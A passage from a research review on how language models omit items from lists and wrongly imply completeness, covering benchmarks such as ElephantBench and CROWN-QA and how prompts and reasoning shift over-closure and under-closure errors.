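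Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran conclude that the main obstacle is retrieving facts from the parameters. Their test with the source page doesn't distinguish facts that were never stored from facts that were stored but not retrieved, because the page supplies both. The results for single facts suggest that failed retrieval explains a good part of the missing facts. But reasoning recovered about half of the unretrieved single facts and added only three points to Claude Opus 4.6's score on lists. Many of the questions concern details from 2017 to 2024 that appear in tables, and the models may never have stored them during training.

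The lists also contained many wrong items. Under a simpler scoring method based on matching text, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a recall of 60% and a precision of 64%. The true figures are probably somewhat higher, because this method misses correct items that the model words differently. Still, a user of these lists has to allow for both invented and missing items.

The scores depend on the reference lists being complete, and each list is based on a single Wikipedia table. An audit of 481 questions found errors in only eight, but the auditors used the same tables, so they couldn't have caught items missing from them. A model that names such an item loses points for a correct answer. The prompt also told the models to give between three and ten items, a hint about when to stop that an ordinary user wouldn't provide.

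Models tested on human genes also mostly chose correct values but left others out. Huang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *SciHorizon-Gene*, asked 27 models about properties that can have several correct values: a gene's synonyms, its related proteins and the tissues in which it is active. Precision was almost always higher than recall. Across models, F1 correlated more strongly with recall (0.96 to 0.97) than with precision (0.69 to 0.86).

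These were multiple-choice questions with the missing values among the options, so the models only had to recognize and select them. The result therefore provides little evidence about free recall, but it shows that a model can give an incomplete answer even when it can see every candidate.

### Recognizing members and listing them

Chen and colleagues directly compared listing with judging. They showed a model 15 English words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter" or "has at least 8 letters". In the listing task, the model wrote down every word that satisfied the rule. In the judging task, it answered yes or no for one word at a time. A program can apply these rules exactly, so the answer key is complete. The model doesn't have to recall any candidates because it is shown all the words.

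The table gives the F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Listing | Judging | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.259 | 0.599 | 0.340 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.405 | 0.657 | 0.252 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.475 | 0.761 | 0.286 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.483 | 0.769 | 0.286 |
| GPT-5.1, no reasoning | 0.673 | 0.932 | 0.259 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no reasoning | 0.881 | 0.961 | 0.080 |
| GPT-5.1, with reasoning | 0.976 | 0.984 | 0.008 |
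| Claude Opus 4.8, with reasoning | 0.964 | 0.999 | 0.035 |

Larger Qwen models were better at both judging and listing, but the gap between the two stopped shrinking. A second version of the test used numbers and rules such as "is even" or "is prime". The Qwen models scored 0.94 to 1.00 at judging these but only 0.66 to 0.79 at listing them, so difficulty with the rules can't explain the gap.

Models may leave out correct words because chat training teaches them to be brief. Chen and colleagues tested this with a version of Qwen2.5 7B that had no chat training. The correct lists averaged 4.9 words. Given the same prompt, the version without chat training listed 8.5 words and the chat version listed 6.8. Their F1 scores were nearly equal, at 0.384 and 0.382. Both versions listed too many words and still missed correct ones, which rules out brevity as the cause for one model at one size.

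Another possibility is that the models can identify the qualifying words but stop at the wrong point. To test this, Chen and colleagues had the models mark each of the 15 words in a fixed format, which removes the decision to stop. The 14B model's score rose from 0.396 to 0.528, still well below the 0.761 it reached when judging words one at a time. Stopping and copying therefore explain part of the gap, and the rest comes from handling the whole set in one pass.

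Reasoning closes the gap because it lets the model go through the words one by one and apply the rule to each. Having the model write the rule as a short program, which a computer then applies to the words, also works. The Qwen models scored between 0.978 and 0.999 on the 15 words this way. The prompt already stated the rule, so the models only had to translate it into code, which makes these scores less impressive.

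Most questions people ask have no such rule. No formula generates the films based on an author's books, for example, so a model still has to recall the candidates, even when it reasons. Chen and colleagues studied one such task, listing all the words with a given meaning, and used the dictionary database WordNet as the reference. Recall rose with model size, from 23% for the 3B model to 58% for the 72B model, so the largest model still missed about four in ten words. Precision was under 25%, but this understates the models' ability because WordNet lacks some genuine synonyms. The researchers didn't test whether reasoning helps with this task.

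They did test reasoning on writing tests for computer programs, where no simple rule produces the answer either. The tests determine which programs count as correct, and tests that are too strict reject correct programs. Without reasoning, the Qwen models' tests for one benchmark accepted only 19% to 42% of the correct programs, usually because the model had got the expected results wrong. Reasoning reduced the gap between judging programs and writing tests from 0.27 to 0.10 for Claude Opus 4.8, but brought no improvement for GPT-5.1.

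Chen and colleagues had Qwen models produce ten varied lists, merged them and asked the same model to judge each candidate item. The merged lists contained at most 55% of the correct items. The lists left after this judging were no better overall than a single attempt, because the models judged their own doubtful suggestions poorly.

The range of models tested limits what these results show about current systems. The comparison across sizes comes from one family, Qwen2.5, with checks on other open models of up to 32 billion parameters. The only closed models are GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, and the gaps they show without reasoning come from a setting that many users never encounter. Chen and colleagues left out Gemini 3 because its reasoning can't be switched off. For rules that a model can apply word by word, the gap seems to come from answering without reasoning first. No one has tested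 whether the gap persists in the strongest models when they reason about open-ended lists.

### Why a reviewer misses omissions

When models review a list, they are much better at removing wrong items than at adding missing ones. Chen and colleagues gave models lists of synonyms and asked them to remove or add words. Some lists were correct, some contained two wrong words, and some lacked two right ones. They repeated the test with GPT-5.1 on the word rules, where the reviewer could see all 15 candidates.

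| Reviewer | Task | Wrong words found | Missing words found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Synonyms | 71% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Synonyms | 86% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Synonyms | 86% | 38% |
| GPT-5.1 | Synonyms | 86% | 57% |
| GPT-5.1 | Word rules | 94% | 64% |

The stronger reviewers seem nearly as good at finding missing words as wrong ones, but they also "corrected" lists that had no errors. The 72B model proposed an average of 5.5 additions per correct list, about five times as many as the smaller models. On the word rules, GPT-5.1 removed something from 64% of the correct lists and added something to 54%. Subtracting these rates from its success rates leaves 30 percentage points for finding wrong words and 9 for finding missing ones, and the 9 could be due to chance. On synonyms, it added words to correct lists more often than it found missing words. Some of those additions may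 have been synonyms that WordNet lacks, but this can't explain the result on the word rules.

Omissions are harder to find than wrong items because checking the items on a list can't reveal the ones left out. Even a reviewer who can judge any item perfectly has to think of a missing item before judging it, which is what the list's author failed to do. If reviewers only remove items, repeated review can raise a list's precision but never its recall.

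Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern in a system that writes school exercises. An automatic grader found 316 missing answers and 33 wrong ones in the system's answer keys. This is weak evidence, because when the grader marked such questions again, it confirmed only a quarter of its "fail" verdicts.

### Answer keys with gaps as training rewards

Developers also use lists written by models to train other models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. If the reward depends on an answer key, a correct answer missing from the key gets no reward, so the key is in effect treated as complete.

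Chen and colleagues measured the effect of incomplete answer keys with pairs of training runs that differed only in the key. In one task, the model had to name a number that satisfied a rule, such as "between 20 and 80 and divisible by 3 or by 5". Keys written by Qwen2.5 14B had 93% recall and 99% precision on similar rules. Training on Qwen's keys gave 95.3% accuracy, compared with 97.2% for complete keys. The difference is small, but complete keys gave higher accuracy in all six pairs of runs.

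In the other task, the model had to name a word with a given meaning. The model-written key contained only 51% of WordNet's answers, and training on it lowered the score by 18.5 points. That figure overstates the harm, because both the better key and the final test came from WordNet. A model trained on the model-written key could lose points for giving a good synonym that WordNet lacks.

Besides missing correct answers, the synonym key also included wrong ones. Before training, about 11% of the model's correct answers earned no reward because they weren't in the key, and about 26% of the answers that did earn a reward were wrong by WordNet's standard. The model mostly gave common words, which the key usually included, so the many rarer words missing from the key affected training less than the key's 51% recall would suggest.

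## How partial recall turns into "only", "all" and "none"

An incomplete list can be right about every item and still mislead a user who assumes it is complete, and adding "only" makes it false. Several things can lead an answer to imply or claim completeness: the way people read lists, the loss of qualifying words, questions that seem to have one answer, and events after the training cutoff. Researchers have measured some of these effects, while others are still conjecture.

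### What a bare list implies

Linguists use the word "implicature" for something a speaker conveys without saying it. Someone who says a woman "was married twice" conveys that she didn't marry a third time, although the sentence would still be true if she had. The philosopher Paul Grice's explanation was that listeners expect a cooperative speaker to make the strongest relevant statement they can. If the speaker says "twice", listeners conclude that "three times" would have been false.

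The survey by Razniewski and colleagues applies this idea to the sentence "Marie Curie brought her daughters Irène and Eve to school". Taken literally, the sentence allows for a third daughter or a son. The survey argues that people would still assume Curie had no other children, because a speaker who knew of any would have hinted at them, for example by saying "only her daughters".

*Coverage of Information Extraction from Sentences and Paragraphs* (Razniewski, Jain and colleagues, 2019) had drawn the opposite conclusion from a very similar sentence about Angelina Jolie. It argued that readers wouldn't assume the children she took to school were all her children, since others might be too young or too old to go. A typical biographical sentence naming Barack Obama's daughters, by contrast, does imply that he has no other children. The 2019 analysis is more convincing because it takes relevance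 into account, and a child who stayed at home isn't relevant to a sentence about a trip to school.

By the same reasoning, a list that answers a direct question should strongly imply completeness. If someone asks "Who has won two Nobel Prizes?", every double winner is relevant, so a list of four names without a caveat suggests there are only four. Adding "among others" or "for example" removes the suggestion. This is an inference from how people understand each other, not a measurement of how they read a chatbot's lists.

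The 2019 study measured whether software can recognize when a Wikipedia passage gives a complete list of children, spouses, band members, employers or places of education. A passage counted as complete if it named everything Wikidata listed for that person or band. Two kinds of classifier learned to predict completeness from the wording. Phrases such as "married twice" suggested a complete list, while "in addition" suggested an incomplete one.

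Their F1 scores ranged from 0 to 0.64 on single sentences and from 0.09 to 0.73 on paragraphs. The survey reports a range of 45% to 75%, which roughly matches the paragraph scores of the better classifier for each relation. These figures shouldn't be read as accuracies, because at least 84% of the passages for every relation were incomplete. A program that always answered "incomplete" would have been right that often, but its F1 would have been 0. Weighted random guessing scored at most 0.16, so the wording contains some information about completeness, but not enough to rely on. The labels were also imperfect because Wikidata itself has gaps.

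A language model learns from text in which some lists are complete and others aren't. It might pick up the human habit of treating a biographical list as complete. It might then make the implication explicit, though this step is conjecture, and turn "Curie and Pauling have won twice" into "only Curie and Pauling have won twice".

### How qualifiers disappear

"Birds fly" and "ducks lay eggs" are generics, sentences that generalize about a group without stating how many of its members they cover. They count as true even though penguins don't fly and male ducks don't lay eggs, but "all birds fly" and "all ducks lay eggs" are false. People often mix up the two forms. *Exceptions, Instantiations, and Overgeneralization* (Allaway, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which people accepted "all ducks lay eggs" about half the time. Even people who had just judged that male ducks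 don't lay eggs accepted it on almost 20% of trials.

Allaway and colleagues tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and a small version of LLaMA 2 for the same confusion. They put a blank in front of 10,488 generics about animals and asked each model for the five best quantifiers to fill it. They counted an answer as an overgeneralization if "all" or "every" was among the five. The rate of overgeneralization ranged from under 10% of the generics to over 90% across this test and a second one with yes-or-no questions. Mentioning an exception, such as "penguins cannot fly", lowered GPT-4's rate substantially on the first test but raised the rates of GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA 2.

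Asking for five quantifiers probably exaggerates the problem, because a model that ranks "most" first and "all" fifth counts as overgeneralizing even though it might never write "all" in an answer. The yes-or-no questions are a more direct test, with separate questions on, for example, whether all birds can fly and whether penguins cannot. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 rejected the "all" sentence and accepted the exception for about 71% of the generics. When they accepted "all", ignorance of the exception could explain only about 7.5% of the cases. In the rest, they accepted both the rule and its counterexample.

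The models also reasoned from generics as if they contained "all". Given "sheep have horns" and "a Yeb is a sheep", GPT-4 agreed in 98.5% of such examples that "a Yeb has horns" follows logically. It doesn't, because a Yeb could be a hornless kind of sheep. When the premises also described sheep without horns, GPT-4 still agreed 73% of the time, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's agreement fell from 88.5% to 12%. The models were asked what follows logically, though assuming that a new sheep has horns is a sensible everyday guess. All four models are now several generations old, so the rates are mainly of historical interest.

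Summaries of research can lose qualifiers in a similar way. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They counted a conclusion as generalized if it was a generic claim, used the present tense or recommended an action. A past-tense conclusion about the patients in one trial counted as restricted.

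According to one abstract, the drug dulaglutide, at a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary omits the dose, the duration and the placebo comparison, and adds a general claim about safety.

The table shows how many summaries of 100 medical abstracts contained a generalized conclusion. Of the abstracts themselves, 20% did.

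| Model | Simple request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made most of the models less accurate. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may have made them more likely, but they didn't test this explanation. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the output is, from 0.7 to zero reduced the odds of a generalized conclusion by 76%.

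The Claude models did not differ significantly from the abstracts, but this does not rule out a difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's share was 40%, twice that of the abstracts.

For 100 medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with ones experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a broad generalization were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries. They describe this as nearly five times as likely, but if a third of the experts' summaries had a generalized conclusion, that odds ratio would mean 71% of the models' summaries did, which is about twice as many.

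The study didn't check whether the broader conclusions were true, and some of the changes it counted are small. For example, one summary changed "was associated" to "is associated" in a finding that linked bariatric surgery to less cancer. Still, someone who asks for a summary of a trial needs to know whom the result covers, and the models often removed that information.

Peters and Chin-Yee found that models turn restricted findings into generics, and Allaway and colleagues found that older models treat generics as "all" statements. Together, these steps could turn a finding about 200 patients into a claim about every patient, but neither study tested both.

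### Questions that seem to have one answer

The question "What birth date was reported for Mother Teresa?" has more than one answer, because some sources give August 26, 1910, and others August 27. A model that recalls only one date has little indication that another exists. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ElephantBench, a test built from 1,094 questions of this kind.

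The test questions came from web pages that the usual quality filters remove from training data, chosen because such pages contain many rarely repeated facts. A language model searched related pages for pairs that disagreed about the same fact, and a second model wrote questions about the disagreements. An AI agent with web access then looked for independent, authoritative support for each answer, and people reviewed the results. The tested models saw only the question and had to answer from their parameters.

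An answer counted as complete if it gave every account in the reference answer (usually two) and no wrong ones. The table shows five of the 32 models.

| Model | All accounts | Some but not all | None, or a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 52.4% | 45.3% | 2.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.0% | 52.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2% | 50.5% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 32.3% | 59.2% | 8.5% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 1.7% | 17.0% | 81.4% |

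Kimi K3 had the best score of the 32 models. It nearly always recalled something correct, but it left out an account on 45% of the questions. Scale can make this error more common. The larger of the two Qwen models recalled far more than the smaller one, but it also gave partial answers more than three times as often, because it had some answer to many more questions.

The wording of the questions can't be the whole explanation, because ElephantBench's prompt told the models to state every value they recalled if reputable sources disagreed, and to mention the disagreement. Ordinary users rarely give such instructions, so models may do worse in everyday use. Testing this would require asking the same questions without the instructions.

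Some omissions may also reflect judgment, since the instruction covered only "reputable" sources and a model could recall a second date but dismiss it. Complete answers about Mother Teresa typically explained that she was born on August 26 and baptized on August 27. An answer that gave only August 26 was therefore right about her birth, although the test scored it as partial. It would still have been false to add that no source gives another date.

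Qwen3.5 4B was asked what date various accounts give for Marilyn Monroe's death. Without reasoning, it gave August 5, 1962, and added that some accounts give August 4. With reasoning, it gave only August 5 and added that "no reputable sources report a conflicting calendar date". This was a false "none", because the model could recall the other date. Pan and colleagues present this as an example of reasoning making an answer worse. Reasoning helped most larger models, and it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's share of complete answers by 14 percentage points.

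Whether a model gave both accounts depended largely on how often the rarer one appeared online. Pan and colleagues counted the pages supporting each account in a public collection of web text. A one-standard-deviation increase in pages supporting the less common account was associated with a 15-point rise in complete answers. The same increase for the more common account was associated with a 14-point rise in partial answers and a 10-point fall in failures. More text about the dominant account seems to help models give an answer, but not indicate that it is disputed. These are correlations from one collection, used because the companies don't disclose most of their training data.

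Consulting several models fills some of the gaps. For 81% of the questions, at least one of the 32 models gave every account. No model did so for the other 206, which include a question about the price of the Freedom 251 phone. Sources put that price at about $4 or $7. If several models had agreed on $4, that would have been poor evidence that nobody had reported another figure.

### Claims that expire

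Even a claim that was correct at the training cutoff can become false later. "No subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT is known" was true for decades but has been false since October 2026. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a set of conditions such as "A or B or not C", each with at most three parts, can all hold at once. With n variables, there are 2ⁿ combinations of true and false to try. A subexponential algorithm takes 2^o(n) steps, where the exponent grows more slowly than n.

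The web page *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)* listed an exponential record of about 1.307ⁿ steps and marked its entry as verified on August 10, 2026. Eleven weeks later, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presented a subexponential algorithm, found by an internal Claude model, with a computer-checked proof. The result refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the 1999 conjecture that no such algorithm exists. A second paper refuted the hypothesis in the same month.

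A model trained before October 2026 can't have learned this. If it answers "none is known" without giving a date, it wrongly treats its knowledge as complete, though many passages in its training text will support that answer. The dated answer, "None was known as of August 2026", remains true.

Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) write in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that hundreds if not thousands of results assumed the hypothesis. Most of these are also "no" claims, of the form "no algorithm solves this problem faster than a certain bound, unless the hypothesis fails". The condition keeps the statement true after the refutation, but a model that drops the condition makes an unconditional claim that has lost its support.

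Many of the results may survive if their bounds are updated to slightly weaker ones. Brunner and colleagues show that much of what was proved from the original hypothesis can be proved in weaker form from a less demanding one, which the new algorithms do not refute. This hypothesis rules out algorithms for 3-SAT whose exponent grows only as fast as n^0.99, or any other fixed power of n below 1.

*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) calculates that algorithms of this design have no advantage on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. The observable universe contains only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms, so no one could write down a problem large enough to benefit. The discovery made "no subexponential algorithm is known" false, but a model that called it a practical breakthrough would also be wrong.

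Some completeness claims go out of date faster than others. New events can't make "Curie was the first person to win two Nobel Prizes" false, although the discovery of an overlooked earlier case could. "Nobody has done this" can become false at any time, and "this is the latest version" almost certainly will. If new versions of a product come out at random times, every six months on average, the chance that none has appeared in the year after a model's cutoff is e⁻², or about 14%.

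The same problem arises when a user mentions a product or event from after the training cutoff. The model couldn't have recalled it, so failing to recall it is no evidence that it isn't real. The model isn't justified in answering "that product does not exist" unless it has another reason to doubt the product's existence. This argument doesn't show how often models make this mistake.

### Why fact-checking misses false "only" claims

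None of these studies counted how often "only", "first", "all" or "none" is false in models' ordinary answers. Allaway and colleagues supplied the sentences, Peters and Chin-Yee counted broad conclusions, and Pan and colleagues counted missing accounts. ElephantBench scores the Monroe answer as partial, the same as an answer that gives August 5 and says nothing about other sources. About 45% of Kimi K3's answers were partial, and the scores would be the same whether none or all of those answers added a false claim such as "no other value has been reported".

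Ordinary fact-checking is also bad at finding these errors. Many automatic fact-checkers split an answer into separate claims and search for evidence on each. A checker could split "Only Marie Curie and Linus Pauling have won two Nobel Prizes" into "Curie has won two" and "Pauling has won two", dropping the "only" that makes the sentence false. Both remaining claims are true, so the answer would get a perfect score.

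Keeping the sentence whole doesn't solve the problem. A search for its words will mostly return pages about Curie and Pauling. The evidence against it is in the biographies of Bardeen, Sanger and Sharpless, which may mention neither. The search might even return the footnote describing Curie as one of only two double winners, which would look like confirmation. For 3-SAT, a checker that counts sources would find decades of papers supporting the old "none" and only a few recent ones against it.

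If the checker finds neither a counterexample nor a complete list and reports "unsupported", the user still doesn't know whether the claim is false or merely unproven. When a model gives a bare list, the checker may have no "only" to examine, even if every reader would take the list as complete.

Programs that extract facts from text face the same difficulty. Razniewski and colleagues noted in 2019 that sometimes more than 90% of the extracted facts are correct, but that measuring what the programs miss requires texts in which someone has marked every relevant fact. As a result, developers usually treat coverage as an afterthought.

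A direct measurement would need questions with answers known to be complete as of a given date, such as the list of double Nobel winners. Models would answer in their own words, and annotators would mark every stated or implied completeness claim and its scope. They would compare each claim with the full list for that scope. The count should also include answers that omit a justified "only", because a model could otherwise get a perfect score by never claiming a list is complete.

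## Testing whether models know when a silent record means no

To measure over-closure and under-closure directly, researchers give a model a record that doesn't contain the fact in question, along with some indication of how complete the record is. The model must decide whether the answer is "no" or "unknown". It doesn't have to recall anything, so a wrong answer usually means it misjudged what the record covers or misapplied the rule for missing facts.

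### One question, two records

Did any paper at the MLConf 2024 conference, in any track, have "calibrated retrieval" in its title? Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, use this invented example to introduce their benchmark, CROWN-QA. The model sees a list of titles, none of which contains the phrase. The titles stay the same, and only the description of the list changes:

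| Description of the list | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Top 20 results of a keyword search, all tracks | Unknown |
| Official index of every title at the conference | No |
| Official index of main-track titles | Unknown |

The search results may leave out a matching paper. The main-track index lists every main-track paper, but a paper in another track could still have the phrase in its title.

A model could get full marks by always answering "no" if every record in a test were complete, or "unknown" if every record were incomplete. Min and colleagues therefore pair each complete record with an incomplete one that contains the same facts, and ask the same question about both. A pair counts as correct only if the model answers "no" for the complete record and "unknown" for the incomplete one. A model that always gives the same answer gets half the questions right but none of the pairs, while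 random guessing gets a quarter of the pairs.

Let O be the over-closure rate, the share of incomplete records for which the model answers "no". Let U be the under-closure rate, the share of complete records for which it answers "unknown". Then

accuracy = 1 − (O + U)/2

pair score = 1 − O − U + B

where B is the share of pairs in which both answers are wrong. Without B, the formula would subtract those pairs twice. A model that always answers "no" has O = 1 and U = 0, so its accuracy is 50% and its pair score is zero.

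### How CROWN-QA describes coverage

The main part of CROWN-QA has 2,500 pairs of invented records about academic requirements, grant eligibility, medical contraindications, legal rules, and proceedings or catalogues. In half the pairs, the incomplete record is partial, like the keyword search. In the other half, it is complete for the wrong scope, like the main-track index. The scope can differ in period, population, attribute or level of a hierarchy.

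A model could pass a simpler test by looking for the word "complete", so Min and colleagues convey coverage in four ways:

1. The text says outright that the list is complete.
2. It says so in other words, such as "the official registry of all X".
3. It only names the type of source, such as a "master index" or a "highlights digest".
4. It prominently mentions a complete source, but this doesn't establish that the displayed list is complete.

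The model chooses between two labels, "certified negative" and "unknown". No record contains the fact in question, so "yes" is never correct.

Min and colleagues tested three fairly small models. The table shows the results when the prompt did not explain when each label applies.

| Model | Over-closure | Under-closure | Pair score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 76.0% | 0.9% | 23.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.8% | 11.8% | 47.6% |
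| Qwen3.5 9B | 37.2% | 21.6% | 42.8% |

All three models gave more unjustified "no" answers than needless "unknown" answers. Gemma answered "no" so often that it almost never gave a needless "unknown", but its accuracy was 61.5%, not far above the 50% it would have got by always answering "no".

Models scored lower on partial records than on scope mismatches. Gemma's pair score was 44% for scope mismatches and 2% for partial records, Haiku's was 69% and 26%, and Qwen's was 58% and 28%. We might have expected the reverse, because a complete official index of the wrong thing looks more authoritative than a handful of search results.

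The labels may have caused some of these errors. The models had to decide whether the absence "licenses a negative answer", with no explanation of what that requires. A model could have taken "certified negative" to mean only that the phrase isn't on the list, which was true every time. Even when the coverage was stated in the text, the pair scores on partial records were only 45% for Qwen, 38% for Haiku and 4% for Gemma. When the prompt included an explanation of the rule and a request for step-by-step reasoning, they rose to 95–100%. The results without the rule are therefore a poor guide to how often these models would give users an unjustified "no".

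### Sources that don't say they are partial

The rule and reasoning didn't help much when the model had to infer coverage from the type of source. The table gives the pair scores for partial records with both aids.

| How the text conveys coverage | Qwen | Haiku | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated outright | 94.9% | 100.0% | 99.4% |
| Stated in other words | 97.1% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| Implied by the type of source | 8.7% | 15.1% | 6.4% |
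| Misleading mention of a complete source | 33.3% | 75.6% | 61.5% |

In one of the pairs that rely on the type of source, the question is whether MLConf 2025 published a paper with "structured prompt plans" in its title. Both records list the same three titles, including "Reliable Evaluation for Planning Agents", but one is labeled as coming from the "master index" of the proceedings and the other from the "highlights digest". A digest is a selection, so a title's absence from it is only weak evidence that the conference didn't publish the paper.

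Across the three models and the four main prompts, 82% to 100% of answers about implicitly complete records were correct, compared with 0% to 27.9% for implicitly partial records. The models usually answered "no" for both kinds of record, which is an error when the record is partial. They made this error with all four types of partial source: activity feeds, update bulletins, highlights digests and briefing summaries. Even for the highlights digest, whose name indicates that it is a selection, no more than 32% of answers were correct under any of these prompts.

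Other prompts produced more "unknown" answers. When Qwen reviewed its first answer, it got 57.7% of the implicitly partial records right, but its score on the complete ones fell to 53.8%. It answered "unknown" about half the time whichever source it saw, and got 14.4% of the pairs right. Across all seven prompts, no model got more than 17.6% of these pairs right.

Min and colleagues set the correct answers when they built the records and inspected a sample by hand. They report no human scores, so we don't know how often people would notice the one phrase that distinguishes the two records. Still, a model that has read about indexes and digests should know that their coverage differs.

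### What instructions change

The table gives over-closure and under-closure rates for all seven prompts, across partial records and scope mismatches. The certificate prompts ask the model to describe the scope of the question and what the evidence covers before judging whether the evidence is complete.

| Prompt | Qwen: over / under | Haiku: over / under | Gemma: over / under |
|---|---|---|---|
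| No rule | 37.2% / 21.6% | 40.8% / 11.8% | 76.0% / 0.9% |
| Rule | 26.9% / 13.2% | 13.3% / 19.6% | 44.6% / 5.4% |
| Rule and reasoning | 27.9% / 4.4% | 12.4% / 7.8% | 24.8% / 4.9% |
| Rule, "unknown" if uncertain | 13.0% / 30.6% | 12.1% / 21.7% | 31.0% / 6.8% |
| Rule and self-check | 8.8% / 42.3% | 16.6% / 13.1% | 51.8% / 2.0% |
| Certificate | 20.4% / 14.0% | 13.3% / 11.0% | 55.6% / 1.9% |
| Certificate and reasoning | 24.6% / 4.0% | 17.6% / 6.6% | 40.3% / 1.6% |

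Compared with the rule alone, adding a general instruction to answer "unknown" if uncertain lowered Qwen's over-closure by 14 points but raised its under-closure by 17. Haiku's results barely changed. Gemma, which had been answering "no" far too often, became more accurate.

Self-checking had no consistent effect. It made Qwen much more cautious, while Haiku and Gemma gave more unjustified "no" answers than with the rule alone.

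Min and colleagues conclude that prompting redistributes errors without consistently fixing them. That fits the results for the two cautious prompts and the implicitly partial sources, but it understates how much the prompt that combined the rule with reasoning helped. Compared with no rule, this prompt lowered both error rates for Qwen and Haiku. It cut Gemma's over-closure by 51 points and raised its under-closure by only four. Pair scores rose from 43% to 68% for Qwen, from 48% to 80% for Haiku and from 23% to 71% for Gemma.

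Reasoning also introduced new errors. Adding reasoning to the rule raised Qwen's accuracy by 35 points on lists openly described as partial, but lowered it by 11 points on scope mismatches. With reasoning added to the certificate, partial records that mentioned a complete source misled Qwen and Haiku much more often. Qwen's accuracy on these records fell by 30 points and Haiku's by 37, while Gemma's rose by 20.

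Training a model to reason may affect it differently from asking it to reason. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares reasoning models with instruction-tuned versions of the same models. The instruction-tuned versions were better at declining unanswerable questions than at answering answerable ones, and the reasoning models lost much of that advantage.

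### Where the certificates go wrong

A completeness certificate has three parts: the scope of the question, the coverage of the evidence, and a judgment of whether the evidence is complete for the question. For the main-track index, the scope is all tracks of MLConf 2024, but the coverage is a complete list of main-track titles only. The correct judgment is therefore "false", which the scoring program converts to "unknown".

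To locate the errors, Min and colleagues had a script find the earliest wrong part of each failed certificate.

| Model | Failed certificates | Scope of the question | Coverage of the evidence | Final judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 858 | 24.4% | 50.1% | 25.5% |
| Haiku | 606 | 23.9% | 45.4% | 30.7% |
| Gemma | 1,438 | 26.7% | 72.0% | 1.3% |

Every model failed most often when describing the evidence, and these errors account for about 60% of the failed certificates overall. This fits the results on implicitly partial sources. If a model describes a highlights digest as a complete list of papers, its conclusion that the list covers the question follows from that description but is useless.

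If ordinary software compared the two descriptions and made the final judgment, it would fix only the errors in the last column, even if it never made a mistake. Those are about a quarter of Qwen's errors, a third of Haiku's and almost none of Gemma's.

The certificates are limited as a diagnosis because what the model wrote may not reflect how it reached its judgment. They still give a person something specific to check, since "complete list of main-track titles" is easier to verify against the source than a bare "no".

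### Real proceedings and drug labels

CROWN-QA also has 533 sets of questions about real documents, each with three versions of the evidence. For 266 sets, the documents are proceedings of language-technology conferences. One version contains every title from the two collections that the question covers, another contains every title from only one of them, and the third contains some titles from both. Min and colleagues used exact matching to check that the phrase being asked about was missing from all three versions.

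The table shows the share of correct answers for the proceedings.

| Model and prompt | Both collections, complete ("no") | One collection, complete ("unknown") | Both collections, partial ("unknown") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rule | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen, rule and reasoning | 88.7% | 99.6% | 66.5% |
| Haiku, rule | 99.2% | 32.7% | 3.0% |
| Haiku, rule and reasoning | 100.0% | 98.1% | 27.8% |
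| Gemma, rule | 99.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma, rule and reasoning | 100.0% | 93.6% | 3.4% |

Given only the rule, Qwen answered "unknown" every time and Gemma answered "no" almost every time, although both received the same documents and instructions. These are the two fixed strategies the paired test was designed to detect.

With reasoning, all three models usually detected when a whole collection was missing. Haiku and Gemma still treated partial lists as complete, so this weakness isn't limited to invented records. Qwen did better on partial lists, getting two-thirds right.

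The other 267 sets use drug labels. One question is whether the "Warnings and Precautions" section of the label for atropine contains the phrase "Impaired Renal Function". The model sees the full section, one subsection, or the label's "Highlights", which include a statement that they don't contain all the information needed to use the drug. With the rule and reasoning, the models got 95% to 100% right for the full section, 100% for the subsection and 85% to 100% for the Highlights. The disclaimer in the Highlights, which the partial lists of titles lacked, probably helped.

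### ClosureBench: following a stated rule

CROWN-QA leaves the model to work out what a record covers. In ClosureBench, Belardinelli and colleagues state in the prompt which kinds of facts are complete, so the model only has to apply the rule.

The benchmark has 320 scenarios, each used under the open-world, closed-world and local closed-world rules, making 960 questions. In one scenario, the question is whether the service with no recorded deployment approval may deploy. The answer is "false" under the closed-world rule, and also under the local rule because the prompt lists permission to deploy among the properties whose records are complete.

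The rule changes the correct answer in 192 scenarios. The other 128 are controls, in which the record implies or explicitly contradicts the statement, so the answer is the same under every rule. A scenario counts as correct only if the model gets all three versions right.

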